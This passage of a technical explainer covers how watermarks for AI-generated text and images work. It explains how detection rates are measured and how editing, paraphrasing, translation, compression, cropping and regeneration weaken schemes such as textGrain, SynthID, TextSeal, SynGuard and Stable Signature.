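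In the largest test, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. It found no statistically significant difference, and people who compared answers side by side in a separate study saw no difference in quality either. With a sample this large, a noticeable drop in overall satisfaction is unlikely. But ratings are a poor way to find rare mistakes, since a user may approve an answer without noticing a wrong date or a bug.

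Tests with checkable answers fill part of this gap. Sander, Chang and colleagues found that TextSeal preserved a model's accuracy on 12 benchmarks. In their 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages, people perceived no difference in quality. A study for the European Commission (2026) concluded that current marking methods do not significantly lower text quality.

The most direct evidence on whether textGrain distorts text comes from Meta's version. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues compared how surprising each chosen token was with how surprising it should have been on average, given the model's probabilities. Without distortion, the average difference should be zero. On this test, textGrain's output was indistinguishable from unwatermarked text. A deliberately incorrect way of drawing tokens failed the test with an average difference of about 0.012 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44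 bits), so the test can detect small errors. The test doesn't measure how people would rate the text, and it can't reveal faults in OpenAI's own code.

### Text that carries little signal

If the model is almost certain of the next token, the key has almost no effect. In SynthID-Text's tournament, nearly all the candidates after "2 + 2 =" are the token "4", so "4" wins whatever values the key assigns. This keeps the answer accurate but leaves no watermark to detect.

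For Aaronson's rule, Sander, Chang and colleagues give a formula for the smallest total score that watermarked text should reach on average:

T + (π²/6 − 1)H

Here H is the total entropy of the text in nats. If 400 tokens each have 1 bit of entropy, as in a choice between two equally likely words, their total entropy is about 277 nats and the expected score is at least 579. Unmarked text averages 400 with a standard deviation of 20, so the watermarked text's expected score is about nine standard deviations higher. If every token is instead as predictable as "Mathematica" in the earlier example, the formula gives only about 414. This is less than one standard deviation above the unmarked average, so the detector would usually miss the watermark.

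Most text falls between these extremes, though much of it is fairly predictable. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long et al., 2025), a paper on watermarks for low-entropy text, reports that in more than 90% of a model's choices, one token has a probability above 50%. A watermark therefore gets most of its signal from a minority of the words.

Code is especially difficult to watermark because a wrong bracket or command can break a program, though names and comments leave some freedom. On 500 short programming problems, with answers of up to 256 tokens, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected 46% of answers watermarked with textGrain, 50% with SynthID-Text and 55% with TextSeal2. Code also repeats itself, and a detection program that uses each window only once gets no signal from the repeats. In long reasoning about programming problems, 34% of positions repeated an earlier window, compared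 with 16% for everyday questions.

Watermarks can be even harder to detect in mathematics. In tests with speculative decoding, TextSeal2 was detectable in only 41% of answers at 2,048 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and textGrain in 38% with OpenAI's own method. TextSeal2 was detectable in 89% of everyday answers a tenth as long, also with speculative decoding.

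The detector can recover some of the lost signal by giving more weight to tokens where the model had a real choice. TextSeal estimates the entropy Hᵢ at each position with a second, often smaller model and assigns the weight

wᵢ = 0.1 + 0.9 × (Hᵢ − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropy in the text. The most predictable token gets a weight of 0.1 and the least predictable gets 1. On the everyday questions, this raised detection of 200-token answers by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the scheme. A variant of the green and red lists for code goes further and watermarks only the high-entropy steps.

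Proofreading also leaves little signal, because a person chose nearly all the words. Suppose a watermark uses green and red lists, and a model corrects 20 tokens in a 500-token essay, all of them to green tokens. The other 480 would contain about 240 green tokens by chance. The total is 260, against an expected 250, so the score is only 0.9. A translation avoids this problem because the model chooses every word. Anthropic says that Claude's translations carry its watermark even when a person wrote the original.

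### Traces left by distillation

Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, but a student model trained on the original model's watermarked outputs can learn part of the watermark.

Suppose a provider's key gives "grey" a higher number than "overcast" after the words "today was cold and". The provider's model then tends to write "grey" after those words. Other keys would favour "overcast", so the scheme is distortion-free when averaged over keys, but the provider uses only this one. A student model that sees enough examples learns to write "grey" too. It picks up thousands of such word preferences without having the key, and its own text then scores slightly above chance in the provider's detector.

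To test for this, the provider can collect a lot of text from the suspect model and score it with the provider's key. It should count each combination of window and token only once, because a phrase the student repeats isn't new evidence. Even a weak trace becomes detectable with enough text. If only 51% of the student's tokens are green, the score reaches 4 after 40,000 tokens, or about 30,000 words, which an ordinary customer of an online service could collect.

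Sander, Chang and colleagues tested this with TextSeal by training a student on watermarked reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. The student inherited a detectable signal from the watermark. An earlier Meta paper, *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), suggests that the watermarked share of the training data can be small. For an open-weight student, the researchers could detect the signal even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with a probability of less than 1 in 100,000 of getting such a result by chance.

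A company that wants to hide distillation could have another model paraphrase the outputs before training on them, which would probably remove most of the watermark signal. It may also want mainly code and mathematics outputs, where the watermark is weakest.

A positive result shows that the student learned from text with the provider's watermark, but not how the student's developer obtained that text. The developer may have queried the provider's model millions of times or collected web pages that other people wrote with the model's help. As more online text carries watermarks, providers will need to compare a suspect model with models that learned only from ordinary web data before they accuse anyone of distillation.

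## Measuring how editing weakens a text watermark

Most of the detection rates in the last section are for unedited model output. People often reword, shorten or translate text before anyone checks it, and each changed word can remove part of the watermark. To interpret a negative result, an assessor needs to know how often the detector still finds the watermark after edits of a known size.

### How to run the test

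1. The tester runs the detector on a large set of human-written passages and sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags a chosen share of them, such as 1%.
2. The model writes watermarked passages on several subjects and at several lengths, including short ones.
3. The tester edits copies of each passage by graded amounts, for example by replacing 10% and then 25% of the words with synonyms. Other copies go through paraphrasing, translation or pasting into a longer document.
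4. The detector scores every copy at the threshold from the first step. The tester reports a detection rate for each subject, length and edit, along with how many tokens changed and how well the meaning survived.
5. The tester makes the same edits to unmarked passages, to check that editing hasn't changed the false-positive rate.

The first step needs more text than many studies use. With 200 human-written passages, a detector whose true false-positive rate is 1% has about a 13% chance of raising no false alarms. With 5,000 passages, it would raise about 50 false alarms, enough to narrow the estimated rate to between roughly 0.7% and 1.3%.

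Some detectors calculate the threshold from a formula instead. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes one that the company announced in December 2026. At a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 91% to 95% of watermarked 256-token answers, more than textGrain, SynthID-Text or TextSeal2. The answers were unedited, so these results don't show which watermark would survive editing best. Checking the detector on human text is still worthwhile because a bug in it could invalidate the formula.

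*WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a paper on watermarking mixture-of-experts models, shows why the last two steps matter. After a second model paraphrased every watermarked passage, detection fell to 34.9% for one watermarked model and 57.0% for another. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked passages that had gone through the same paraphrasing, so the threshold still kept false positives low. On a scale of similarity in meaning, where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones score 1, the paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored only 0.13. The paraphrasing therefore removed much of the watermark while preserving most of the meaning.

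The key and the language of the text can also affect the results. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (2026) scores the same texts under several keys, which separates the effect of the key from that of the sample. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical report on textGrain, says that settings tuned on English need recalibration for Chinese, so a provider should repeat the test in each language it serves.

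### How weak tests mislead

Some studies report only the AUC, the probability that a random watermarked passage scores higher than a random unmarked one. The AUC averages over every threshold, including ones that would wrongly flag half of human writing. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUC of 0.91 finds only about a third of watermarked passages at a false-positive rate of 1%.

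Another common summary is the F1 score, which combines the detection rate R with the share P of flagged passages that really are watermarked:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Researchers often choose the threshold that gives the best F1, so the false-positive rate changes from one test to the next. The F1 scale is also misleading. If half the test passages are watermarked, a detector that flags every passage has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

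A test that uses only long passages can hide large losses in watermark signal. A 1,600-token passage has about twice the z-score of a 400-token one, so it can lose half its signal and still be as easy to detect as an unedited 400-token passage. Averaging over subjects can also hide losses, because good results on essays can offset poor results on mathematics.

Badly made edits can make a watermark look weaker than it is. In one example from *RMCW* (2026), a paper on a watermark designed to survive deletions, an automatic synonym program replaced the preposition "at" with "atomic number 85" (At is the symbol for astatine, element 85). No human editor would make this change, so a detector's failure on such text is weak evidence of how it would handle competent rewriting.

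The actual edit can also be larger or smaller than the tester intended. In one set of simulated edits in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, every document should have kept at least 30% of its watermark signal, but between 4% and 33% of documents kept less, depending on the watermark and the type of edit.

### textGrain after synonym replacement

OpenAI's figures for textGrain are easier to interpret because they use a fixed target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection was 80% for unedited psychology passages of 200 tokens and 95% for those of 400 tokens, but it was much lower for edited text. The journalist Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026) reports in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered detection in 400-token text from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%. A 400-token passage has about 300 words, so these edits changed about 30 and 75 words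 respectively.

Rijo writes that the watermark pattern "mostly disappears" when someone rewords or translates the text. Fan says that truncating the text can also cause a detector to miss the watermark. OpenAI warned that strong results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use.

### Why detection falls so steeply

A detector calculates each token's score from that token and the window of tokens before it. Changing one token therefore also spoils the scores of the tokens that follow it. Suppose the window is four tokens long. A score then survives only if all five tokens are unchanged. If an editor changes a share r of the tokens, scattered at random, the share of scores that survive is

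(1 − r)⁵

If each score depends on five tokens, changing 10% of the tokens at random leaves about 0.9⁵ = 59% of the scores intact, and changing 25% leaves about 0.75⁵ = 24%. The remaining scores behave like those of unmarked text, so a z-score of 6 drops to about 3.5 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

The threshold makes the fall look even more sudden. A false-positive rate of 1% requires a z-score of 2.33. Passage scores vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of about 1, so the detector would flag over 99.9% of the unedited passages, about 89% after the first edit and about 18% after the second. The first edit removes 41% of the signal but lowers the detection rate by only 11 percentage points, because most passages still score well above the threshold.

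This calculation is an illustration, not textGrain's published design. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI's detection rates of 92%, 66% and 17% correspond to average z-scores of about 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4. The two edits would have left about 73% and 37% of the signal, a smaller loss than the one calculated in the five-token example. These estimates are rough because some passages carry a stronger watermark than others, and replacing one word can change several tokens.

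The length of the window makes a large difference:

| Tokens that affect each score | Scores left after changing 10% of tokens | Scores left after changing 25% | z-score of 6 falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 56% | 4.9, then 3.4 |
| 3 | 73% | 42% | 4.4, then 2.5 |
| 5 | 59% | 24% | 3.5, then 1.4 |

*WeaveMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks that carry a short message, gives some evidence for this effect. After synonym substitution at a rate of 30% in 200-token texts, a rival scheme with a one-token window recovered a 12-bit message 25.9% of the time, compared with 19.7% for WeaveMark, which used a two-token window. WeaveMark had performed better than the rival at 10% and 20%. The window explains only part of the difference, because the rival also influenced word choice more strongly, which reduced text quality somewhat. A drawback of short windows is that they recur more often, which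 gives a forger more chances to learn which tokens the key favours after a particular word.

The position of the edits also affects how much the watermark weakens. In the five-token example, 40 scattered changes in a 400-token passage leave about 236 scores intact. Rewriting one continuous block of 40 tokens instead removes only those 40 scores and the next four, leaving 356. The z-score then falls from 6 to about 5.3 instead of 3.5. A report that gives only the percentage of changed words omits this difference.

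More text can make up for the loss, but the length needed rises quickly with the amount of editing. Because the z-score grows with the square root of the length, a passage that keeps a share s of its signal must be 1/s² times as long to regain its original score. In the five-token example, the passage must be 2.9 times as long after a 10% change and about 18 times as long after a 25% change.

This helps explain why published results can seem to conflict. A strong watermark can remain detectable after a loss that would make a weaker one undetectable. In one test in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, edits left on average 28% to 35% of the signal, yet the detector found 88% to 98% of the documents. With a third of the signal left, detecting 88% of passages at a false-positive rate of 1% would require an original z-score of about 10.5, nearly three times the 3.7 estimated for textGrain.

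### SynthID-Text under four kinds of editing

In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SynthID-Text and their modified version of it, SynGuard. They used 200 watermarked passages from a small open-weight model and 200 human-written ones, all 200 tokens long. The table shows the share of watermarked passages that each detector found and, after the slash, the share of unmarked passages it wrongly flagged.

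| Edit | SynthID-Text | SynGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Synonyms, 30% setting | 98% / 0.5% | 98% / 1% |
| Synonyms, 50% setting | 91% / 3.5% | 97% / 1% |
| Synonyms, 70% setting | 82% / 3.5% | 96% / 3% |
| Pasted into text 5 times as long | 98.5% / 24.5% | 95% / 17% |
| Pasted into text 10 times as long | 100% / 43.5% | 98.5% / 22.5% |
| Light paraphrase | 91.5% / 16% | 93.5% / 3% |
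| Paraphrase with reordering | 89.5% / 23% | 90% / 5% |

The detection rates in different rows aren't directly comparable, because Han and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 for each test. SynthID-Text appears to find every passage pasted into text ten times as long, but only at a threshold that also flags 43.5% of human writing. A separate run of the same test flagged 53%.

SynthID-Text seems to withstand synonym substitution far better than textGrain does, but the comparison is doubtful because the 70% setting probably overstates how many words changed. If each score depended on five tokens and 70% of all tokens really changed, only about 0.2% of the scores would survive, too few for any detector to find 82% of the passages. The program masked a word and filled the gap with the word another language model ranked most probable, which could often be the original. It also stopped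 early when it ran out of suitable words. The results suggest that SynthID-Text survives light substitution, but they don't show that it survives when most words are replaced.

Copy-paste mixing only dilutes the signal. If someone adds r times as much unmarked text, the z-score of the whole document becomes

z / √(1 + r)

With r = 10, a z-score of 6 falls to 1.8. Searching shorter stretches, as TextSeal's detector does, may still find the intact passage, but it won't help with paraphrase, which damages the signal throughout the text.

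Back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back, weakened detection the most. With Chinese as the intermediate language, the SynthID-Text detector found 67.5% of watermarked passages and wrongly flagged 22.5% of unwatermarked ones. Its F1 score of 0.71 was barely above the 0.67 that comes from flagging everything. The detector did best with Japanese, where it found 71.5% and wrongly flagged 3%. Han and colleagues attribute these differences mostly to the quality of the translation program. A poor translation changes more of the text, so a test that uses one weak program may overstate how much a good one would weaken the watermark.

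### SynGuard's use of meaning

SynthID-Text's keyed numbers depend on the exact words in the window. If a paraphrase replaces "the weather today was cold" with "it was chilly today", the numbers for the following words change completely. SynGuard adds a second signal that depends on the meaning of the preceding text. An extra model converts that meaning into a preference for certain tokens, and passages with similar meanings should produce similar preferences.

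When the model picks the next token, SynGuard combines three sets of scores:

model's score + δ × meaning-based score + (1 − δ) × SynthID score

The setting δ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the meaning-based signal counts. The detector uses the same balance:

s = δ × (s_meaning + 1)/2 + (1 − δ) × s_key

Here s_meaning is the average meaning-based preference for the tokens in the text, on a scale from −1 to 1, and s_key is the average of SynthID's zeros and ones. If δ is 0.5 and a watermarked text has s_meaning = 0.4 and s_key = 0.6, the total is 0.65, compared with about 0.5 for unmarked text. A thorough paraphrase might reduce s_key to the chance level of 0.5 but s_meaning only to 0.3, which gives a total of 0.575. The text would then keep about half of its margin over unmarked text, whereas SynthID-Text alone would have lost its entire signal.

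Han and colleagues report that SynGuard performs especially well after paraphrasing and back-translation. Using different thresholds, SynGuard and SynthID-Text each detected about 90% of passages paraphrased with reordering, but SynGuard wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked text, compared with 23% for SynthID-Text. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then at a false-positive rate of 1%, SynGuard would detect about 73% of these passages and SynthID-Text about 37%. Across all the attacks, SynGuard improved the F1 score by an average of 11.1%.

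Han and colleagues also offer a proof that the watermark survives any edit that preserves meaning if δ is large enough. The proof assumes that the new words fit the meaning-based preferences about as well as the old ones. This often fails in their own tests, where SynGuard missed 10% of passages after the heavier paraphrase, even with a lenient threshold.

SynGuard took 12.93 seconds per iteration in its developers' speed test, compared with 6.09 for SynthID-Text, because it has to run an extra model. If Anthropic and Google used it, they would need that extra time for every answer, including the great majority that nobody ever checks. The tests used models with only 1.3 billion parameters, so they don't establish how SynGuard would affect the quality of a leading model's answers.

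### Comparison with other methods of marking text

Puccetti's study for the European Commission compares watermarks with other ways to mark or recognise AI text, including metadata, style classifiers and logging, in which a provider keeps records of its system's output. He judges them on five requirements from the AI Act:

- effectiveness, or how well a method separates AI text from human text
- robustness, which covers both a method's maturity and its resistance to editing
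- reliability, which includes consistency across subjects and resistance to forgery
- accessibility, or how easily people can run the check and understand the result
- interoperability, or whether one check can work across providers.

Puccetti finds that current methods come close to meeting each requirement, but no single method meets them all. Watermarks are relatively robust, and signed metadata is relatively reliable. For general-purpose text, he suggests using both, possibly with logging and classifiers as additional evidence. For sensitive material such as medical documents, he recommends metadata, which makes sense because a forged attribution could do more harm there than a missing one.

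His definition of robustness is too broad to answer an assessor's main question, because a method could do well either by having been tested by many companies or by surviving heavy rewriting. He completed the study in January 2026, nine months before OpenAI published textGrain's results. Those results show that a commercial watermark can work well on clean text of moderate length and still fail after someone replaces a quarter of the words.

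### How much of the signal has to survive

Statistical theory can show when edited text no longer contains enough evidence for any detector. Suppose a share ε of the n tokens in a text still carries the watermark. The total signal grows in proportion to εn, while random variation in the total grows in proportion to √n, so detection becomes difficult once the number of watermarked tokens, εn, falls to around √n. That is about 20 tokens (5%) in a 400-token text and 100 tokens (1%) in a 10,000-token text. The true limits also depend on how strong the watermark is at each token.

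Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee extend this analysis to predictable text. They write the surviving share as ε = n^(−p) and use Δ = n^(−q) for the probability that the model picks a token other than its most likely one. Larger values of p and q mean heavier editing and more predictable text. As n grows, detection is possible only below these boundaries:

- textGrain with a fixed number of columns: p + q = 1/2
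- Aaronson's rule: 2p + q = 1

The boundaries differ in predictable text because the total evidence grows roughly as nε²Δ² for textGrain and as nε²Δ for Aaronson's rule. If q is zero, meaning the model has plenty of choice throughout, both boundaries reduce to p = 1/2, the √n limit. With n = 10,000 and q = 0.4, Δ is about 2.5%. Ignoring constants, about 40% of textGrain's signal would then have to survive editing, compared with about 6% for Aaronson's rule.

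Those limits apply to the best possible detector. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, adding up the scores already reaches the boundary. A better detector can't move it, but can reduce the number of missed texts faster as length increases. With more columns and a sufficient entropy budget, the boundary moves outwards, and the simple sum no longer reaches it. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a detector that does, without needing to know how much of the text was edited. They also construct a simple scheme with the same entropy loss as textGrain that remains detectable in some cases where textGrain doesn't. This suggests that a provider could preserve variety with less loss of detectability.

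The theory treats each token's signal as surviving independently of the others. In a real text, neighbouring scores depend on some of the same tokens, so one edit can spoil several at once. The boundaries also describe very long texts, so they don't predict the detection rate for a 200-token email.

### Whether a determined editor can always remove the watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can resist every attacker who wants to keep the text's quality. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

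1. The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the original prompt.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a long enough series of them can lead from any good answer to almost any other.
3. The detector rarely flags good answers that were written without the key.

Under these assumptions, a long series of changes produces a text that is almost unrelated to the model's original and is effectively a random choice from all the good answers to the prompt. By the third assumption, the detector flags few of those answers, so the watermark is gone. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme. A provider could make the detector flag more of the good answers, but it would then also wrongly flag answers that people wrote themselves.

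The first assumption is plausible because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. It becomes more so as models improve, since an attacker can use a model as the judge. The second is harder to defend. There may be no chain of small, acceptable changes between two good essays with different arguments, and a long chain may be impractical to follow.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions behind the proof that watermarks can be removed. Even after hundreds of changes, every text still showed traces of its origin. Automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time, so errors accumulated. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but in only 10% when counting just the texts that people judged to still be good. These results weaken the claim that removal is always practical, but they don't refute the proof, which allows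 the attacker more steps and a better judge. Models have improved since then, so attackers may now have judges that are right more than 77% of the time.

Another reply is to prove that a watermark survives when the attacker's abilities are limited. In *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, Abdalla and Vershynin (2025) propose a scheme that they call unremovable even by an adversary with access to most of the model. This need not contradict the 2023 argument, because a proof that holds for one definition of the attacker can fail for a broader one. A provider that advertises such a guarantee should specify which edits it covers. Most people who defeat a text watermark won't need an attack as elaborate as the 2023 one, since ordinary rewording or translation often removes enough of the signal.

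## Watermarking images and testing what survives editing

Image watermarks generally survive compression and other everyday changes much better than text watermarks survive rewording, but many fail when another AI model redraws the picture.

Images have more room than text for a hidden signal. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture consists of about 3.1 million numbers from 0 to 255, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Changing any of them by 1 makes no visible difference. Goedecke (2026) points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that text lacks this room because readers notice almost any change to a sentence.

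Suppose a key assigns +1 or −1 at random to each of the picture's 3.1 million numbers, and a program adds these values to the numbers. The detector subtracts the picture's average from each number, multiplies the result by the key's value for that number, and adds up the products. If the numbers typically lie about 50 from the average, the total for an unmarked picture is around zero, with a standard deviation of 50 × √3,145,728, or about 89,000. The mark adds about 3.1 million to the total, which is 35 standard deviations, compared with 6 for the 400-token passage in the earlier example.

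This surplus lets the mark survive a lot of damage. If compression reduced the pattern to a fifth of its strength, the score would still be about 7. But the detector has to line up its key with the picture. Shifting the picture by a single pixel pairs each number with the wrong +1 or −1, so the score falls to about zero even though the pattern is still at full strength.

### Marking a finished image

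Modern systems use neural networks to learn a better pattern. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, describe the most common training method, which a system called HiDDeN made popular. It trains an encoder, which adds a message to a picture, together with a decoder, which reads the message back:

1. The encoder takes a picture and a random message, for example 48 bits long, and produces a slightly altered copy.
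2. A program damages the copy by blurring, cropping or compressing it.
3. The decoder reads a message from the damaged copy.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce a combined error:

   L = (errors in the message) + λ × (visible difference from the original)

The setting λ balances robustness against image quality. Over many rounds, the encoder learns to put the signal where these kinds of damage rarely erase it. The provider then drops the damage step, runs the encoder on every picture it generates and keeps the decoder to check for the watermark.

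The fourth step requires knowing how a small change in the encoder's output would affect the decoder's errors. JPEG, the usual format for photos online, makes this difficult because it rounds numbers, and a small change before rounding usually makes no difference afterwards. Designers therefore often train with a smooth approximation of JPEG. The resulting mark resists the kinds of damage they anticipated but may fail against others.

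The main deployed example is SynthID's image mark. Google DeepMind (2023) said at launch that the mark would remain detectable after someone added filters or changed the colours and brightness. By October 2026, more than 180 billion images and videos carried SynthID marks, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The EBU, an association of broadcasters, reports that OpenAI now adds SynthID to the media its tools generate.

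### Marks placed during generation

A provider can also build the mark into the process that creates the picture. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and a separate network, the image decoder, turns the finished latent into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open-weight model often used in watermark research, the latent of a 512 by 512 pixel picture has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers.

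Tree-Ring puts its mark in the starting noise. Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, describe how it works:

1. A program applies a Fourier transform to the noise, which describes it as a sum of waves.
2. It replaces part of the result with a fixed pattern of rings and reverses the transform. The model then generates the picture from this noise.
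3. To check a picture, the detector runs the diffusion steps backwards. This process, called inversion, gives an estimate ẑ of the starting noise.
4. The detector measures how far the estimate is from the stored pattern W:

   d = (1/|M|) Σ |Wᵢ − F(ẑ)ᵢ|

F is the Fourier transform and M is the set of positions that the pattern covers. A small distance indicates that the watermark is present. Tree-Ring carries no message, so detection shows only whether the mark is there. Rings look the same when rotated, which should make the mark resistant to rotation, but inversion can fail on a rotated image. ZoDiac's developers, who built a related method, found that all but one of the watermarks they tested failed after rotation.

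Gaussian Shading puts a message in the starting noise. Each number in ordinary noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. The program scrambles the message with a key and uses the resulting bits to set the signs, leaving the sizes of the numbers random. Without the key, the result looks like ordinary noise. The 16,384 numbers hold 64 copies of a 256-bit message, so the detector can estimate the starting noise from the picture, read the signs and take a majority vote on each bit. If editing flips 30% of the signs at random, the vote on a given bit is still wrong less than once in 1,000 times.

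Stable Signature builds the watermark into the model's image decoder. The developer first trains a watermark encoder and decoder as in HiDDeN and keeps only the watermark decoder, then fine-tunes the image decoder until the watermark decoder reads the same 48-bit signature in every picture the model makes. Watermarking then requires no extra step when the model generates a picture. Pictures also carry the mark when other people download the model and run it unchanged, unlike text watermarks that depend on a separate program.

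### The threshold for a 48-bit mark

To check for a 48-bit signature, the detector counts how many of the bits it reads match the provider's. In an unmarked picture, each bit should match with a probability of one half, like a coin toss, so about 24 match by chance. The probability of at least 41 matches is

P(X ≥ 41) = Σ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸, for k from 41 to 48

C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. For k = 41 it is about 73.6 million, for k = 42 about 12.3 million and for k = 43 about 1.7 million. Adding the terms for k = 44 to 48 brings the sum to 87,825,941. Dividing by 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, gives 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. About three in 10 million unmarked pictures would therefore reach the threshold.

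The threshold of 41 allows for seven wrong bits. If edits flip each bit of a marked picture independently, the same formula with a different probability gives the detection rate:

| Share of bits that still match | Average number of wrong bits | Pictures with at least 41 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.4 | 99.8% |
| 90% | 4.8 | 90% |
| 85% | 7.2 | 57% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 23% |
| 70% | 14.4 | 1% |

Researchers often report only the average share of matching bits, which they call bit accuracy, but the same average can correspond to very different detection rates. With an average of 75%, the detector finds about 6% of images if every image has lost bits at the same rate, but about 50% if half the images are undamaged and the other half match only by chance.

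Longer marks can tolerate more damage. At a similar false-positive rate, a 64-bit mark needs 52 matching bits (81%), compared with 85% for the 48-bit mark. *WaveMark* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires only 46 of 64 bits (72%) because it allows a false-positive rate of about 3 in 10,000.

Searching for one user among many requires a stricter matching threshold than checking for a single signature. If a provider gave each of a million users a different random 48-bit signature and compared an unmarked picture with all of them at the single-signature threshold, it would find at least one false match about 27% of the time.

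The calculation also assumes that the detector's readings from unmarked pictures behave like coin tosses. Providers should test this on real photographs, because a trained network's readings may not behave that way and false alarms can involve real people. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had flagged five images that politicians said weren't AI-generated or edited.

### Compression, cropping and screenshots

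Compression and cropping damage a watermark in different ways. JPEG compression saves space partly by discarding faint, fine detail, where an invisible watermark is easiest to hide. A provider can compensate with a stronger watermark, but a strong enough one becomes visible. Cropping and resizing may leave the remaining signal at full strength, but they move it, so the detector may check the wrong positions.

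Cao and colleagues tested several watermarks on 100 images each. The table shows bit accuracy after common edits, where random guessing would give 50%.

| Watermark | Where the mark goes | JPEG | Blur | 50% crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | Finished picture | 99.8% | 99.6% | 52% |
| Stable Signature | Image decoder | 85% | 84% | 99% |
| Gaussian Shading | Starting noise | over 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% |
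| PRC | Starting noise | 79% | 82% | 67% |
| WaveMark | Starting noise | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |

VINE withstands compression almost perfectly but loses nearly all of its message after cropping, so a vendor that reported only the JPEG result would overstate its robustness. Stable Signature has 85% bit accuracy after JPEG compression. If bit errors are independent, a detector that requires 41 matching bits would detect only a little over half of the images.

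PRC's results show that putting a mark in the starting noise doesn't guarantee robustness. WaveMark, Cao and colleagues' own method, also uses the starting noise. But it stores 31 copies of each bit in different places and at different scales, so one kind of damage is less likely to affect them all.

The crop test filled the missing area with black. If the rest of the picture stayed in place, this was a milder test than an ordinary crop, which also shifts what remains. Compression tests can also vary in severity. Bistroń and Piotrowski note that the same nominal setting, such as "JPEG quality 50", causes different amounts of damage depending on the software and the picture. They recommend reporting the measured damage alongside the error rate.

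A screenshot may resize the picture, crop it and save it in a new format, and a social network may then compress it again. A mark that survives each change separately may not survive all of them together. The screenshot also drops any signed metadata, so the watermark may be the only evidence left.

*Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) says Google's watermark is meant to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (Ars Technica, July 2026) also describes the watermark as durable, but argues that it doesn't solve the problem of AI misinformation. These descriptions don't include detection rates, so an assessor can't use them to estimate how likely SynthID is to survive a particular screenshot.

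Some watermark weaknesses are hard to fix once the pictures are in circulation. Bistroń and Piotrowski studied systems that store each part of the message in its own block of the picture and train the detector separately from a fixed encoder. Training these detectors further on compressed pictures made their readings worse. The encoder had already determined how much of the signal could survive.

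### Ordinary AI editing

Many people now use AI to remove a stranger from a holiday photo or change the background. They may have no interest in the watermark, but the editing program can still erase it. Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning*, explain why. A diffusion-based editor first adds noise to the picture's latent z₀:

z = √a · z₀ + √(1 − a) · noise

It then removes the noise while following the user's instructions. The setting a, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the original remains. A bigger change to the picture usually requires a smaller a.

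The ratio of watermark to noise is proportional to a/(1 − a). This is 9 when a = 0.9 and about 0.11 when a = 0.1, so the heavier edit reduces the ratio by a factor of 81. Removing the noise damages the watermark further, because many invisible watermarks resemble faint noise and the editor's model has learned to remove noise. The model rebuilds the faces and buildings that users care about, but it was not trained to restore the watermark.

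Gu and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical results, so their paper supports the explanation but doesn't show how often real editors erase marks. They suggest measuring this with W-Bench, a benchmark that tests watermarks on AI-edited pictures. The compression results can't replace such a test, because an editor may remove most of the signal and still leave a picture looking sharp.

The editing program can add its own mark. Since February 2025, Google Photos has added SynthID to pictures edited with its Reimagine tool. However, Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warns that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, are too small for SynthID to label and detect. An edited picture may therefore carry the mark of the system that generated it, the editor's mark, both or neither. If only the editor's mark remains, the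 assessor can tell that AI was involved but not which system made the original picture.

### Regeneration

In regeneration, another model redraws the whole picture in a way that is meant to keep its content. The result may look almost the same, but its pixels are newly generated.

In the example with 3.1 million numbers, compression weakened the pattern, and a larger picture would have provided more evidence to make up for the loss. Complete regeneration leaves no pattern in the new pixels, so the expected score is zero however large the picture is. Bistroń and Piotrowski describe this as damage to the carrier, meaning the pixels that held the message. They expect regeneration to become more effective as image models improve, without any extra effort from the person using it.

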